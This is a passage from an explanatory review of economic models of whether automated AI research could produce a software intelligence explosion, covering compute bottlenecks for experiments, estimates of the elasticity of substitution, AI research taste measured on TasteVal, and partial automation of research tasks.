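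Nobody has published the share. Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments, but it may be changing fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave γ and the share out of their own calculation, and instead check whether one more ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%.

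The estimate of γ is weak, since it comes from 2023 and combines two studies with different tasks and models. The figure of 6.5 is better measured, but it comes from compute, and better algorithms may not be a perfect substitute. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a researcher describes experiments on algorithms from 2012 to 2023, which found that new methods saved more compute the larger the scale of training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a related estimate of 1.5-fold yearly progress for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. They illustrate the danger with an extreme formula:

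$$Q = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Here better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T, after which capability stays at T² until training compute grows. Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that this limit would stop progress on a fixed stock of chips. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing, and AI researchers with a fixed supply might look for different methods.

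### A power or a logarithm

Elasticities describe small changes around the present level. The long-run shape of growth depends on how the effective workforce responds when effective compute has grown a thousandfold or a millionfold. Suppose first that it keeps rising as a power θ (theta) of effective compute, so that $L = (CA)^{\theta}$. Jones's equation then becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda\theta} A^{1+\lambda\theta-\beta}$$

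This is the previous section's equation with λθ in place of λ. With fixed compute, it produces a singularity if λθ exceeds β, so a θ of 2 halves the λ needed and a θ of 0.5 doubles it.

Now suppose that the workforce rises only with the logarithm of effective compute:

$$L = 1 + \ln(CA)$$

If effective compute, CA, starts at 1, this workforce starts at the same size as L = CA and at first responds just as strongly to increases in CA. It later falls behind because each doubling of CA adds the same number of researchers instead of doubling the workforce.

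A logarithmic workforce rules out a singularity if λ is at most 1. The growth rate of A is $\delta L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$. Since L and A are at least 1, that rate can't exceed δL, which gives

$$\frac{d\ln A}{dt} \le \delta\,(1 + \ln C + \ln A)$$

If compute grows at a steady rate g, ln C is gt. The logarithm of A therefore grows at most roughly exponentially, so A is finite at every date. With β = 0 and λ = 1, A can still outgrow every ordinary exponential.

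If β is above zero, even exponential growth is out of reach. Multiplying Jones's equation by $\beta A^{\beta-1}$ gives

$$\frac{d(A^{\beta})}{dt} = \beta\delta\,(1 + gt + \ln A)^{\lambda}$$

In the long run the term gt dominates the bracket, so $A^{\beta}$ grows as $t^{1+\lambda}$ and A grows as $t^{(1+\lambda)/\beta}$. The percentage growth rate of A approaches $(1+\lambda)/(\beta t)$, which falls towards zero. It falls because exponential growth in compute adds roughly the same number of effective researchers each year, so the percentage growth of the workforce shrinks while ideas keep getting harder to find.

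The following table compares the two forms for λ = 1 and β = 0.8. A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of one doubling per year. The power law uses θ = 1, which gives the growth exponent of 1.2 from the first section.

| Years elapsed | Power law, fixed compute | Logarithm, fixed compute | Logarithm, compute growing 2.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 14.7 | 6.2 | 11 |
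| 5 | 368 | 13 | 29 |
| 7 | 44 million | 23 | 58 |

The first two columns differ by about 5% after a year, but only the power law leads to a singularity, which occurs a little after year seven. In the last column, compute grows about 340-fold in seven years, yet A still ends up below the 128 it would have reached had it kept doubling every year.

The calculation with ECI assumes the power law. Each doubling of compute adds the same number of ECI points, and a constant γ means that each point multiplies the effective workforce by the same factor. If each point instead added the same number of effective researchers, the workforce would grow with the logarithm of compute.

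### Why the data don't settle it

Plotting capability against compute doesn't settle which of the two forms is right, because the shape of the curve depends on the scale used to measure capability. For example, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the odds that one will beat the other, and an extra 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. A chart in the Windows on Theory post shows the ratings of chess programs rising roughly in a straight line over the years, apart from a plateau from about 1997 to 2007. Ord points out that one could equally call such steady progress exponential, because the odds of beating a fixed opponent multiply by the same factor each year.

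Measures of general AI capability have the same ambiguity. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon has grown exponentially, so its logarithm has risen in a straight line. Windows on Theory treats that logarithm as a kind of Elo rating for tasks, where a model has an even chance of completing a task whose rating equals its own. We can't tell from either scale whether an extra point, or a doubling of the horizon, adds a fixed amount to research output or multiplies it.

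Changing the scale used to measure progress can't create or remove a singularity if both scales are unlimited. When a quantity becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm. Ord notes that super-exponential growth, however, can disappear when one takes the logarithm. Anyone who claims that AI progress is accelerating therefore needs to specify the scale.

It would help more to measure research output directly on a fixed problem while varying the models' ability and the number of agents. METR's expenditure curves are a start, but they cover only a handful of models on one task, too few to distinguish a power from a logarithm. In a separate note on measuring ability, METR (2026) explains that a single score is an adequate summary only if extra spending barely changes it. Where extra spending raises the score a lot, the measure has to include the budget, or a gain from more compute could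 be mistaken for a gain in ability.

Some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. Ord's example is the average time a machine runs between failures, which becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100%. He thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this, since an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kind of tasks in the test. A singularity in efficiency could also leave AI systems worse than people at some parts of research, which includes both problems whose answers a computer can check and work that lacks such a check. Much recent progress has come from training on the first kind, and Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make today's methods succeed at the second.

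## Can more AI thinking make up for scarce experiments?

The equation L = CA includes only the compute that runs the AI researchers. It leaves out the experiments in which they train models to test their ideas. If they have to wait for the results of those experiments, a much larger AI workforce might speed up research only a little.

Experiments already account for most of what AI companies spend on research compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on compute for research and development in 2024. About 10% of that went to final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments in a broad sense: trial runs of various sizes, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that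 disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took 12.3% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

The OpenAI estimate relies on press reports of investor documents, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. It also measures spending, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably account for less than 90% of the calculations.

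### Two inputs instead of one

Economists often describe a process that needs two inputs with a constant-elasticity production function. Let L be the amount of thinking, X the compute available for experiments and R the research effort that the two produce together:

$$R = \left[\omega X^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\omega) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The weight ω (omega) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much experiments matter. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ = 1, the formula becomes $R = X^{\omega}L^{1-\omega}$. Doubling both inputs doubles R for any σ.

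Suppose that the weights are equal, that both inputs start at 1, and that only the amount of thinking grows. Research effort then rises as follows:

| Increase in thinking | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000-fold | 2.0 | 11 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | no limit | no limit |

The caps in the bottom row follow from the formula. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative, so the term containing L shrinks towards zero as L grows. Only the term for experiments remains, and R cannot exceed

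$$R_{\max} = \omega^{-\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}\, X$$

With equal weights and X = 1, the cap is 2 raised to the power σ/(1 − σ), which is 2 for σ = 0.5 and 16 for σ = 0.8. A greater weight on experiments lowers the cap. If that weight, ω, is two thirds, the cap for σ = 0.8 is about 5.

Research effort, R, replaces the workforce in Jones's equation, so the speed of progress is proportional to R to the power λ. This makes the initial burst from automation much smaller. With λ = 0.5, a ten-thousandfold larger workforce would make progress a hundred times faster if thinking were the only input, but only about 3.3 times faster with σ = 0.8 and equal weights.

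### The threshold for a singularity

The percentage growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is now

$$g_A = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

With fixed compute, a singularity requires R to keep growing fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. How fast R grows depends on σ, as Whitfill and Wu show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In the notation used here, their conditions are:

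| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for a singularity | With λ = 1 and equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| σ < 1 | β < 0 | β below 0 |
| σ = 1 | (1 − ω)λ > β | β below 0.5 |
| σ > 1 | λ > β | β below 1 |

When σ exceeds 1, thinking eventually accounts for nearly all research effort, and the threshold is the same as before. At σ = 1, a 1% increase in thinking raises research effort by only (1 − ω)%, so the loop is weaker. If experiments took two thirds of a company's research budget, ω would be two thirds, and a singularity would require λ to be more than three times β. When σ is below 1, research effort hits its cap, and a singularity then requires a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as researchers find more. In that case, a fixed human staff could also produce a singularity. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible, and it conflicts with the evidence from other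 industries that ideas get harder to find.

Research could still progress a great deal if σ is slightly below 1. At σ = 0.9 and equal weights, the cap is 512 times the starting level, so research might accelerate for a long time before the shortage of experiments stopped it.

The cap also rises in proportion to the compute available for experiments. If that compute grows at a steady rate g and σ is below 1, A eventually grows at λg/β, the rate Jones's rule gives for a human workforce growing at g. Automation no longer multiplies this rate. At a return to research of 0.8, algorithmic efficiency would grow at 0.8g in the long run, compared with 4g if AI researchers needed no experiments.

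### Estimating σ from companies' choices

Most estimates of σ come from other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, gives estimates for labour and capital that range from about 0.45 to 0.87. With equal weights, those values cap research at between 2 and 100 times its present speed. A well-known estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7, which gives a cap of about 5 times.

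Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate for AI research itself. They looked at how four companies (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper. A company that keeps its costs as low as possible chooses its research compute X and its human staff H so that

$$\ln\frac{X}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

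where w is the wage and r the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises by a factor of $2^{\sigma}$. That is a 41% increase for σ = 0.5 and a fourfold increase for σ = 2. The slope of compute per employee against relative prices therefore gives an estimate of σ.

Whitfill and Wu had to estimate or assume much of their data. They took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from other staff. They found reliable wages in financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and filled the gaps from job postings and salary websites. For the price of compute, they used rental rates for the chips each company was probably using. They had no figures for most companies' research compute. According to a news report, OpenAI's research spending in 2024 was a third of its training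 spending, so they assumed this ratio for every company in every year and applied it to Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. They also assumed that AI did none of the research before 2025.

On this basis σ comes out at 2.58, far above the threshold of 1. But the equation assumes that a given amount of compute is as useful for research when the leading models are huge as when they were small. Researchers working on larger models may need larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. This adds a term for training compute, T:

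$$\ln\frac{X}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + (1-\sigma)\ln T + \text{constant}$$

In this version σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra thinking without extra experiments would add nothing. Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates in several ways:

| Sample or method | σ, any compute counts | σ, frontier-scale experiments |
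|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to isolate price changes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the main estimates, which allow for errors in the data, are roughly 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7. They lie on opposite sides of the threshold of 1, so the choice between the two models matters more than the statistical noise. The result in the first column is less secure than its range suggests. Calculating compute prices differently lowers σ to 0.89, which would imply a cap, although a high one, and the estimate from 2020 onwards is too imprecise to rule out values below 1.

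### Why the two models disagree

Both models start from the fact that companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute and a shrinking share on wages. In the first model, the price of compute fell steeply relative to wages, and companies spent relatively more on compute as it became cheaper, as they would if it could replace staff. In the second model, the companies were buying experiments, which became more expensive because the size of a leading AI model grew faster than the price of compute fell. Companies spent relatively more on experiments despite the higher price, which suggests that they could not do without them.

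Whitfill and Wu do not say which model is right. The first has better data, but if it described research correctly, accounting for training compute should not have changed σ. Instead, σ fell from 2.58 to about zero.

The assumption about research compute is a particular problem for the second model, because if research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier-scale experiments never changes. The estimate of σ then depends on whether companies with a given amount of training compute employed fewer people when staff became more expensive relative to compute. They did not, which in this model implies a σ near zero. But the headcounts include sales and product staff, whom AI companies hired for reasons that have little to do with the mix of inputs in research.

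An error in the ratio would not distort the estimates if it were the same factor every year. Epoch AI's split suggests a nine-to-one ratio of research to training compute at OpenAI in 2024, if only the final runs of released models count as training and everything else counts as research. Nobody knows how that ratio has changed since 2014, and an unnoticed trend could distort both estimates.

### Do experiments have to be large?

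Forethought thinks the manufacturing estimates exaggerate the bottleneck. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while automated research could change the ratio by a factor of thousands or more. They also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise production around an abundant input. Forethought suggests that very fast AI researchers could reorganise in days or weeks.

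Forethought also argues that research needs experiments rather than compute itself, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and train twice as many trial models of a given ability. Both inputs in the production function double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition for a singularity is again λ > β.

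The middle ground is easy to work out. Suppose that the number of useful experiments on fixed hardware grows as A to the power η (eta), where η is between 0 and 1. If σ is below 1, experiments are the scarce input and research effort eventually grows as $A^{\eta}$. A singularity then requires

$$\eta\lambda > \beta$$

When η is 1, the compute needed for an experiment falls as fast as the compute needed to run an AI researcher. When η is 0, every useful experiment must use a fixed fraction of the largest training run's compute. Better algorithms would then improve the experimental model and the leading model equally, and the company could not run more experiments than before.

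Sceptics believe η is close to 0, because what works in a small model may fail in a large one. Forethought replies that researchers can extrapolate from small runs. It also argues that if frontier-scale experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years, because leading training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute and the world can now run far fewer experiments at that scale. Forethought sees no sign of such a slowdown. AI researchers could also design better experiments or stop unpromising ones early. The reason Forethought ranks as roughly the most important is that AI can improve by several routes, some of which need no compute-heavy experiments, so a shortage of compute would be a bottleneck only if it held back all of them.

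Forethought concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which puts the cap at 32 or higher if the weights are equal. It considers a cap below 10 implausible, but bases this judgement on conversations with AI researchers rather than data. It estimates a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute rises a hundred-thousandfold within a year without new hardware.

### Gains that depend on scale

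The best evidence for the sceptics comes from experiments on past algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train a language model 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that gain by removing the period's main inventions from small models one at a time. Together, the inventions they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain. Even with generous allowances for those they could not test, such as better data, the total was under 100-fold. Over eleven years, a 100-fold gain is about 1.5-fold a year, whereas a 22,000-fold gain is about 2.5-fold a year.

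Scale explains much of the gap. The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, with the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew from 8-fold to 29-fold as the performance target rose. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the advantage reaches 352-fold. A second change, which rebalanced model size and the amount of training data, added a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale and much less in small models. In total, they can explain a 3,360-fold gain at the frontier, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the two changes that depend on scale.

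This weakens Forethought's historical argument, since measured progress may have held its pace partly because training runs kept growing. Gundlach and colleagues show that efficiency can appear to rise without any new ideas. If a company trained the same modern design with more compute each year, the design's measured advantage over the LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, while its advantage over last year's algorithm would stay at zero.

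The difference also gives a rough value for η. If efficiency rose 1.5-fold a year for small trial models and 2.5-fold at the frontier, η would be about 0.44. With σ below 1, λ would have to be about 2.3 times β to produce a singularity. But these rates come from a period when compute was growing quickly, and the frontier figures are a long extrapolation from models that Gundlach and colleagues trained, which had fewer than 30 million parameters.

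Small experiments could still be useful, though. Most of the inventions they tested gave about the same saving at every size, so a small trial would have shown roughly how much they saved. The transformer was already clearly better in small models, although researchers who tested it only there would have underestimated its value. Gundlach and colleagues trained a series of small models and found that its advantage grows with scale, and a company short of compute might do the same. A harder case, which they raise as a possibility, is an algorithm that looks worse in small models but better in large ones, which researchers might never discover without more compute.

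### How well AI chooses experiments

An AI researcher that can get the same result with half the experimental compute has the same effect on research as doubling that compute. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this ability, which researchers often call taste, in *TasteVal*. They gave 20 AI models eight research problems, such as choosing the training data for a small language model. Each model could only describe experiments and interpret the results. A second AI system, the same one in every run, wrote and executed the code, so differences in programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Each run allowed 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip and as much thinking as the model could fit into 120 hours.

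Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits and with the same coding system. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt served as the baseline. A model's compute multiplier is the compute the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the compute the model needed. If the expert needed 40 hours of compute and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2.

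GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, most of it pay. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since then (interval 1.7 to 5 months). If the recent pace lasted a year, a fixed stock of chips would do the work of a stock 16 times as large.

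The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly. Models' scores at the end of the 40 hours, relative to the experts' scores, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. So recent models have become much quicker at reaching a level an expert can reach, but have not gone far beyond it. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature. None of the human submissions did either, so the lack of novelty may be due more to the problems than to the models.

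TasteVal provides some direct evidence on whether thinking can replace experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn ran an earlier model, Opus 5.0, with different amounts of thinking and the same limit on compute. Its multiplier rose as it thought more. In the most intensive setting, the model had to keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It was then 1.38 times as compute-efficient as at its normal maximum level of thinking, and a run cost 53% more. But the interval for that 1.38 estimate is 0.86 to 2.18, so the last increase in thinking may have had no effect.

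Predicting an experiment's result well might also substitute for running it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models closed about half the gap in accuracy between guessing that the score would stay the same as last time and the limit set by random variation. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap around 2030.

These problems are easier than most research at an AI company because they run on one chip and the model gets a fast, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. The multiplier also describes experiments run one after another. A multiplier of 2 means getting the same result in half the time on the same hardware, which doesn't mean needing half as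 many chips. TasteVal doesn't test how well a model chooses which problem to work on.

### What better choices would do to the loop

In the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, more capable models help research only by doing better work with each unit of inference compute. If they also choose better experiments, they get more out of each unit of experimental compute, and a shortage of chips for experiments does less to limit the feedback from AI capability to research.

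On TasteVal, the multiplier has recently doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each point raises effective experimental compute by about 15%. Jaffe and Sherburn use this figure in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, assuming that AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. The loop then sustains itself if γ, the exponent describing how well capability substitutes for copies, is above about 0.21, which is true for most of the estimated range of 0.15 to 0.3. If a third of the research budget still went to human researchers, γ would have to be in the upper half of that range, and no value in the range would be high enough once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

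Jaffe and Sherburn also put their figure into the AI Futures Model, a simulation for forecasting AI progress. This raised the share of runs in which better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last from 51% to 88%. They call both results naive extrapolations, since both assume that the recent trend, which covers less than a year, continues and that taste improves as fast in research at AI companies as it does in eight problems on a single chip. The simulation also assumes that the choice of problems improves at the same rate.

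### Trials that could settle σ

Companies choose their staff and compute together, and for many reasons, so past spending is poor evidence about σ. Experimenters could avoid this problem with a randomised trial that gives research teams, or groups of AI agents, different amounts of compute and labour and measures how much each group improves an algorithm.

The trial would have to vary both thinking and experimental compute, because σ determines how their relative value changes as one becomes scarce. Suppose an extra unit of either input is equally valuable to one group, and a second group has ten times as much thinking relative to experimental compute. For the second group, an extra unit of experimental compute would be worth 100 times as much as an extra unit of thinking if σ is 0.5, but only about three times as much if σ is 2. A difference that large should be visible even in noisy results.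 The experimenter would also have to test whether the improvements hold up in much larger models, and few organisations outside the leading AI companies have the compute for that.

Whitfill and Wu wrote in 2025 that they planned to run randomised trials to estimate σ. Nobody appears to have published results from one, and in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, still cited the 2025 estimates. TasteVal's comparison of thinking levels is half of such a trial, since it varied the amount of thinking but kept the compute budget at 40 hours. Repeating it with budgets of, say, 10 and 160 hours would complete the trial, at least for small problems.

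## What if humans still do part of the research?

Research involves many tasks, such as choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing the code and deciding what the results mean. The equation L = CA assumes that AI can do all of them. If it can do only some, people must still do the rest, and a shortage of people could hold back research just as a shortage of experiments could.

Economists model research split between humans and AI by applying the constant-elasticity function from the previous section to the tasks themselves. The elasticity σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. In that case, if AI writes code a thousand times faster but humans still decide what to test, research speeds up only until those decisions become the bottleneck.

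### The most that partial automation can add

Suppose that there are L human researchers and that AI can do a share α of the tasks. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, shows that research capacity cannot exceed

$$R_{\max} = \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

even with unlimited AI labour. For σ = 0.5, the cap is 100 times the human level when AI can do 90% of the tasks and 10,000 times when it can do 99%.

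At this value of σ, the model works like a project whose tasks are done one after another, so the total time is the sum of the times for each task. If nine tenths of the tasks take no time, only a tenth of the work is left. The whole staff can then work on that tenth and finish it ten times faster, which makes the project a hundred times faster overall. The cap depends heavily on σ. With 90% of tasks automated, it is 10 times the human level if σ is 0, but 100,000 times if σ is 0.8.

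With a limited AI workforce, research capacity stays below the cap. If N is the number of human researchers whose work the AI could match, capacity for σ = 0.5 is

$$R = \frac{1}{\alpha^2/N + (1-\alpha)^2/L}$$

as long as people work only on the tasks AI cannot do. If AI labour is too scarce for that, people also help with the automated tasks, and capacity is simply L + N. The table sets L to 1.

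| AI workforce, as a multiple of human staff | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 55 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 93 | 926 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 99 | 5,050 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |

When AI can do 90% of the tasks, increasing the AI workforce from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 7% to research capacity. With an AI workforce of 10, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds almost nothing, because there is too little AI labour to spread across them. If λ is below 1, the speed of progress rises by a smaller percentage than research capacity.

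### Gradual automation and steady growth

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones model machines taking over research tasks one after another, assuming σ is below 1. If automation stops before it covers every task, human effort eventually becomes the scarce input again. Technology reaches a higher level than it would have without the automation, but its long-run growth rate is still λ/β times the growth rate of the human workforce.

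Now suppose that machines take over a constant fraction q of the remaining human tasks every year. The same people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so the cap on research capacity rises at the rate q/(1 − σ) even if nobody joins the staff. If the staff also grows at rate n, the long-run growth of technology is

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\left(n + \frac{q}{1-\sigma}\right)$$

This is steady exponential growth. If the economy-wide return to research is 1/3, σ is 0.5 and the human workforce grows by 3% a year, technological growth rises from 1% to 4.3% a year when machines also take over 5% of the remaining tasks each year. After 46 years, people would still be doing a tenth of the tasks. The formula holds only if machines multiply fast enough to stay abundant, and the three economists show that they do for a wide range of values.

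If machines do every task, human labour no longer limits research, and the model produces a singularity when β is below λ. So automating the last few tasks can turn compound growth into a singularity, even if automating all the others did not.

A singularity no longer requires complete automation if σ is 1 or more. For example, suppose σ is 1, β is 0.5, and machines do half the tasks both in research and in producing goods. The economy then reaches a singularity if 1% more ideas raises output by more than 0.5%. Aghion, Jones and Jones consider a σ below 1 the natural case, partly because with a σ above 1, accumulating machines could produce explosive growth without further automation.

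### Weak links in the economy

Charles Jones has since developed the argument under the name "weak links". *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary paper, applies it to the whole American economy. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP. At σ = 0.5, making the tasks it performs infinitely productive would raise GDP by only about 2%. Doing the same for cognitive work worth a third of GDP would raise GDP by half. These calculations assume that workers replaced by AI don't move to the remaining tasks, so they understate the gain if those workers can move.

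Past growth depended on machines spreading to new tasks as well as improving at old ones. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks. That figure assumes σ = 0.3 and falls to 57% at σ = 0.1. It also relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks machines took over and when, a method they call "heroic".

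Jones and Tonetti simulate a future economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. If machines improve as they have in American business as a whole, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their previous trend. The results for the next 75 years look almost the same whether people keep 3% of the tasks forever or machines eventually take over all of them, although only complete automation leads to a singularity. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, incomes become infinite, but not until around 2060.

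The results are slow partly because of weak links and partly because the simulations use a β of 3, the economy-wide estimate, which makes ideas much harder to find than the estimates for software do. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that Jones expects automation to come too late, and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth cannot accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, so the disagreement is largely about how soon that will happen.

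### Two ways for AI to improve

Research on AI could behave differently from the economy as a whole, because AI progress determines how quickly people's share of the work shrinks. Tadepalli's model includes that feedback.

It also addresses a weakness in the equation L = CA. The equation counts only the total amount of research labour, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute, which includes doing a task better with the same compute.

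The model holds human staff and chips constant. If A measures efficiency, the AI workforce is N = CA, as before. Each 1% gain in A also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ% (mu):

$$1-\alpha = A^{-\mu}$$

The cap on research capacity then grows as A to the power μ/(1 − σ), while the AI workforce grows in proportion to A. In the long run, capacity grows only as fast as the slower of the two. A singularity therefore requires both

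$$\lambda > \beta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\lambda\mu}{1-\sigma} > \beta$$

(Tadepalli measures technology on a more general scale, but the resulting conditions are equivalent.) The condition on efficiency, λ > β, is the threshold for fully automated research with fixed compute. The other condition requires AI to learn new tasks quickly enough. For example, with λ = 1, β = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, each tenfold gain in efficiency must let AI take over at least 44% of the remaining human tasks.

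Tadepalli's model can reach a singularity even though people always keep some tasks, because faster progress also speeds up automation. In Aghion, Jones and Jones's model, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so growth is steady.

If AI becomes more efficient but learns new tasks too slowly, the tasks left to people become the bottleneck and the growth rate falls. Growth in the compute that runs AI researchers doesn't prevent this, since AI labour is already abundant. More training compute could help if it produced models that can do more of the tasks. If AI learns new tasks quickly but efficiency lags, the company has to spread a workforce that grows too slowly over more tasks. Research capacity can never exceed the combined labour of people and AI, however many tasks AI can do.

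### Estimating the two conditions

To test the conditions, Tadepalli turns each into a return that has to exceed 1. The efficiency return is λ/β. By the rule for human research, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. Tadepalli uses staff numbers at leading AI companies for research labour, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. For efficiency, he takes a weighted average of four estimates:

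| What the estimate measures | Yearly gain in efficiency | Weight | Return it would imply alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running openly released models at a fixed score on science questions, excluding cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.4 |
| Compute needed to train a language model to a fixed standard | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.2 |
| The part of language-model progress that doesn't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 1/6 | 0.1 |
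| Compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.1 |

The average gain is 2.5-fold a year, which gives a return of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). The first estimate gets the most weight because it measures the cost of running models, which determines how many AI researchers a company can afford. But it covers only a few open models from April 2024 to November 2025.

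Nobody has published a list of AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli infers capability from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He assumes a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. He also assumes the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than a given length falls as a power of that length. With the power law fitted to METR's tasks, these assumptions imply that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work.

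Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in the horizon to better software and the rest to larger training runs, which a model with fixed compute must exclude. He takes σ = 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of automation because nobody has estimated how well research tasks substitute for one another. He estimates a capability return of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

So capability has probably been improving fast enough, while efficiency is almost exactly at the threshold. But the capability estimate is based on little data about long tasks. Only 15 tasks in the sample took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, so Tadepalli has to assume that the same pattern continues for projects that take weeks or months.

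### What the 49% means

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of the uncertain inputs from ranges based on the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws:

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither improves fast enough | 7% |

The 49% is the share of input combinations that would produce a software intelligence explosion if the model were right, and it depends on the ranges and weights Tadepalli chose. He stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion. Roughly half the draws fall above the threshold of 1 because his central estimate is close to it, with wide uncertainty on both sides. A fall of about 6% in the efficiency return would move that estimate below 1.

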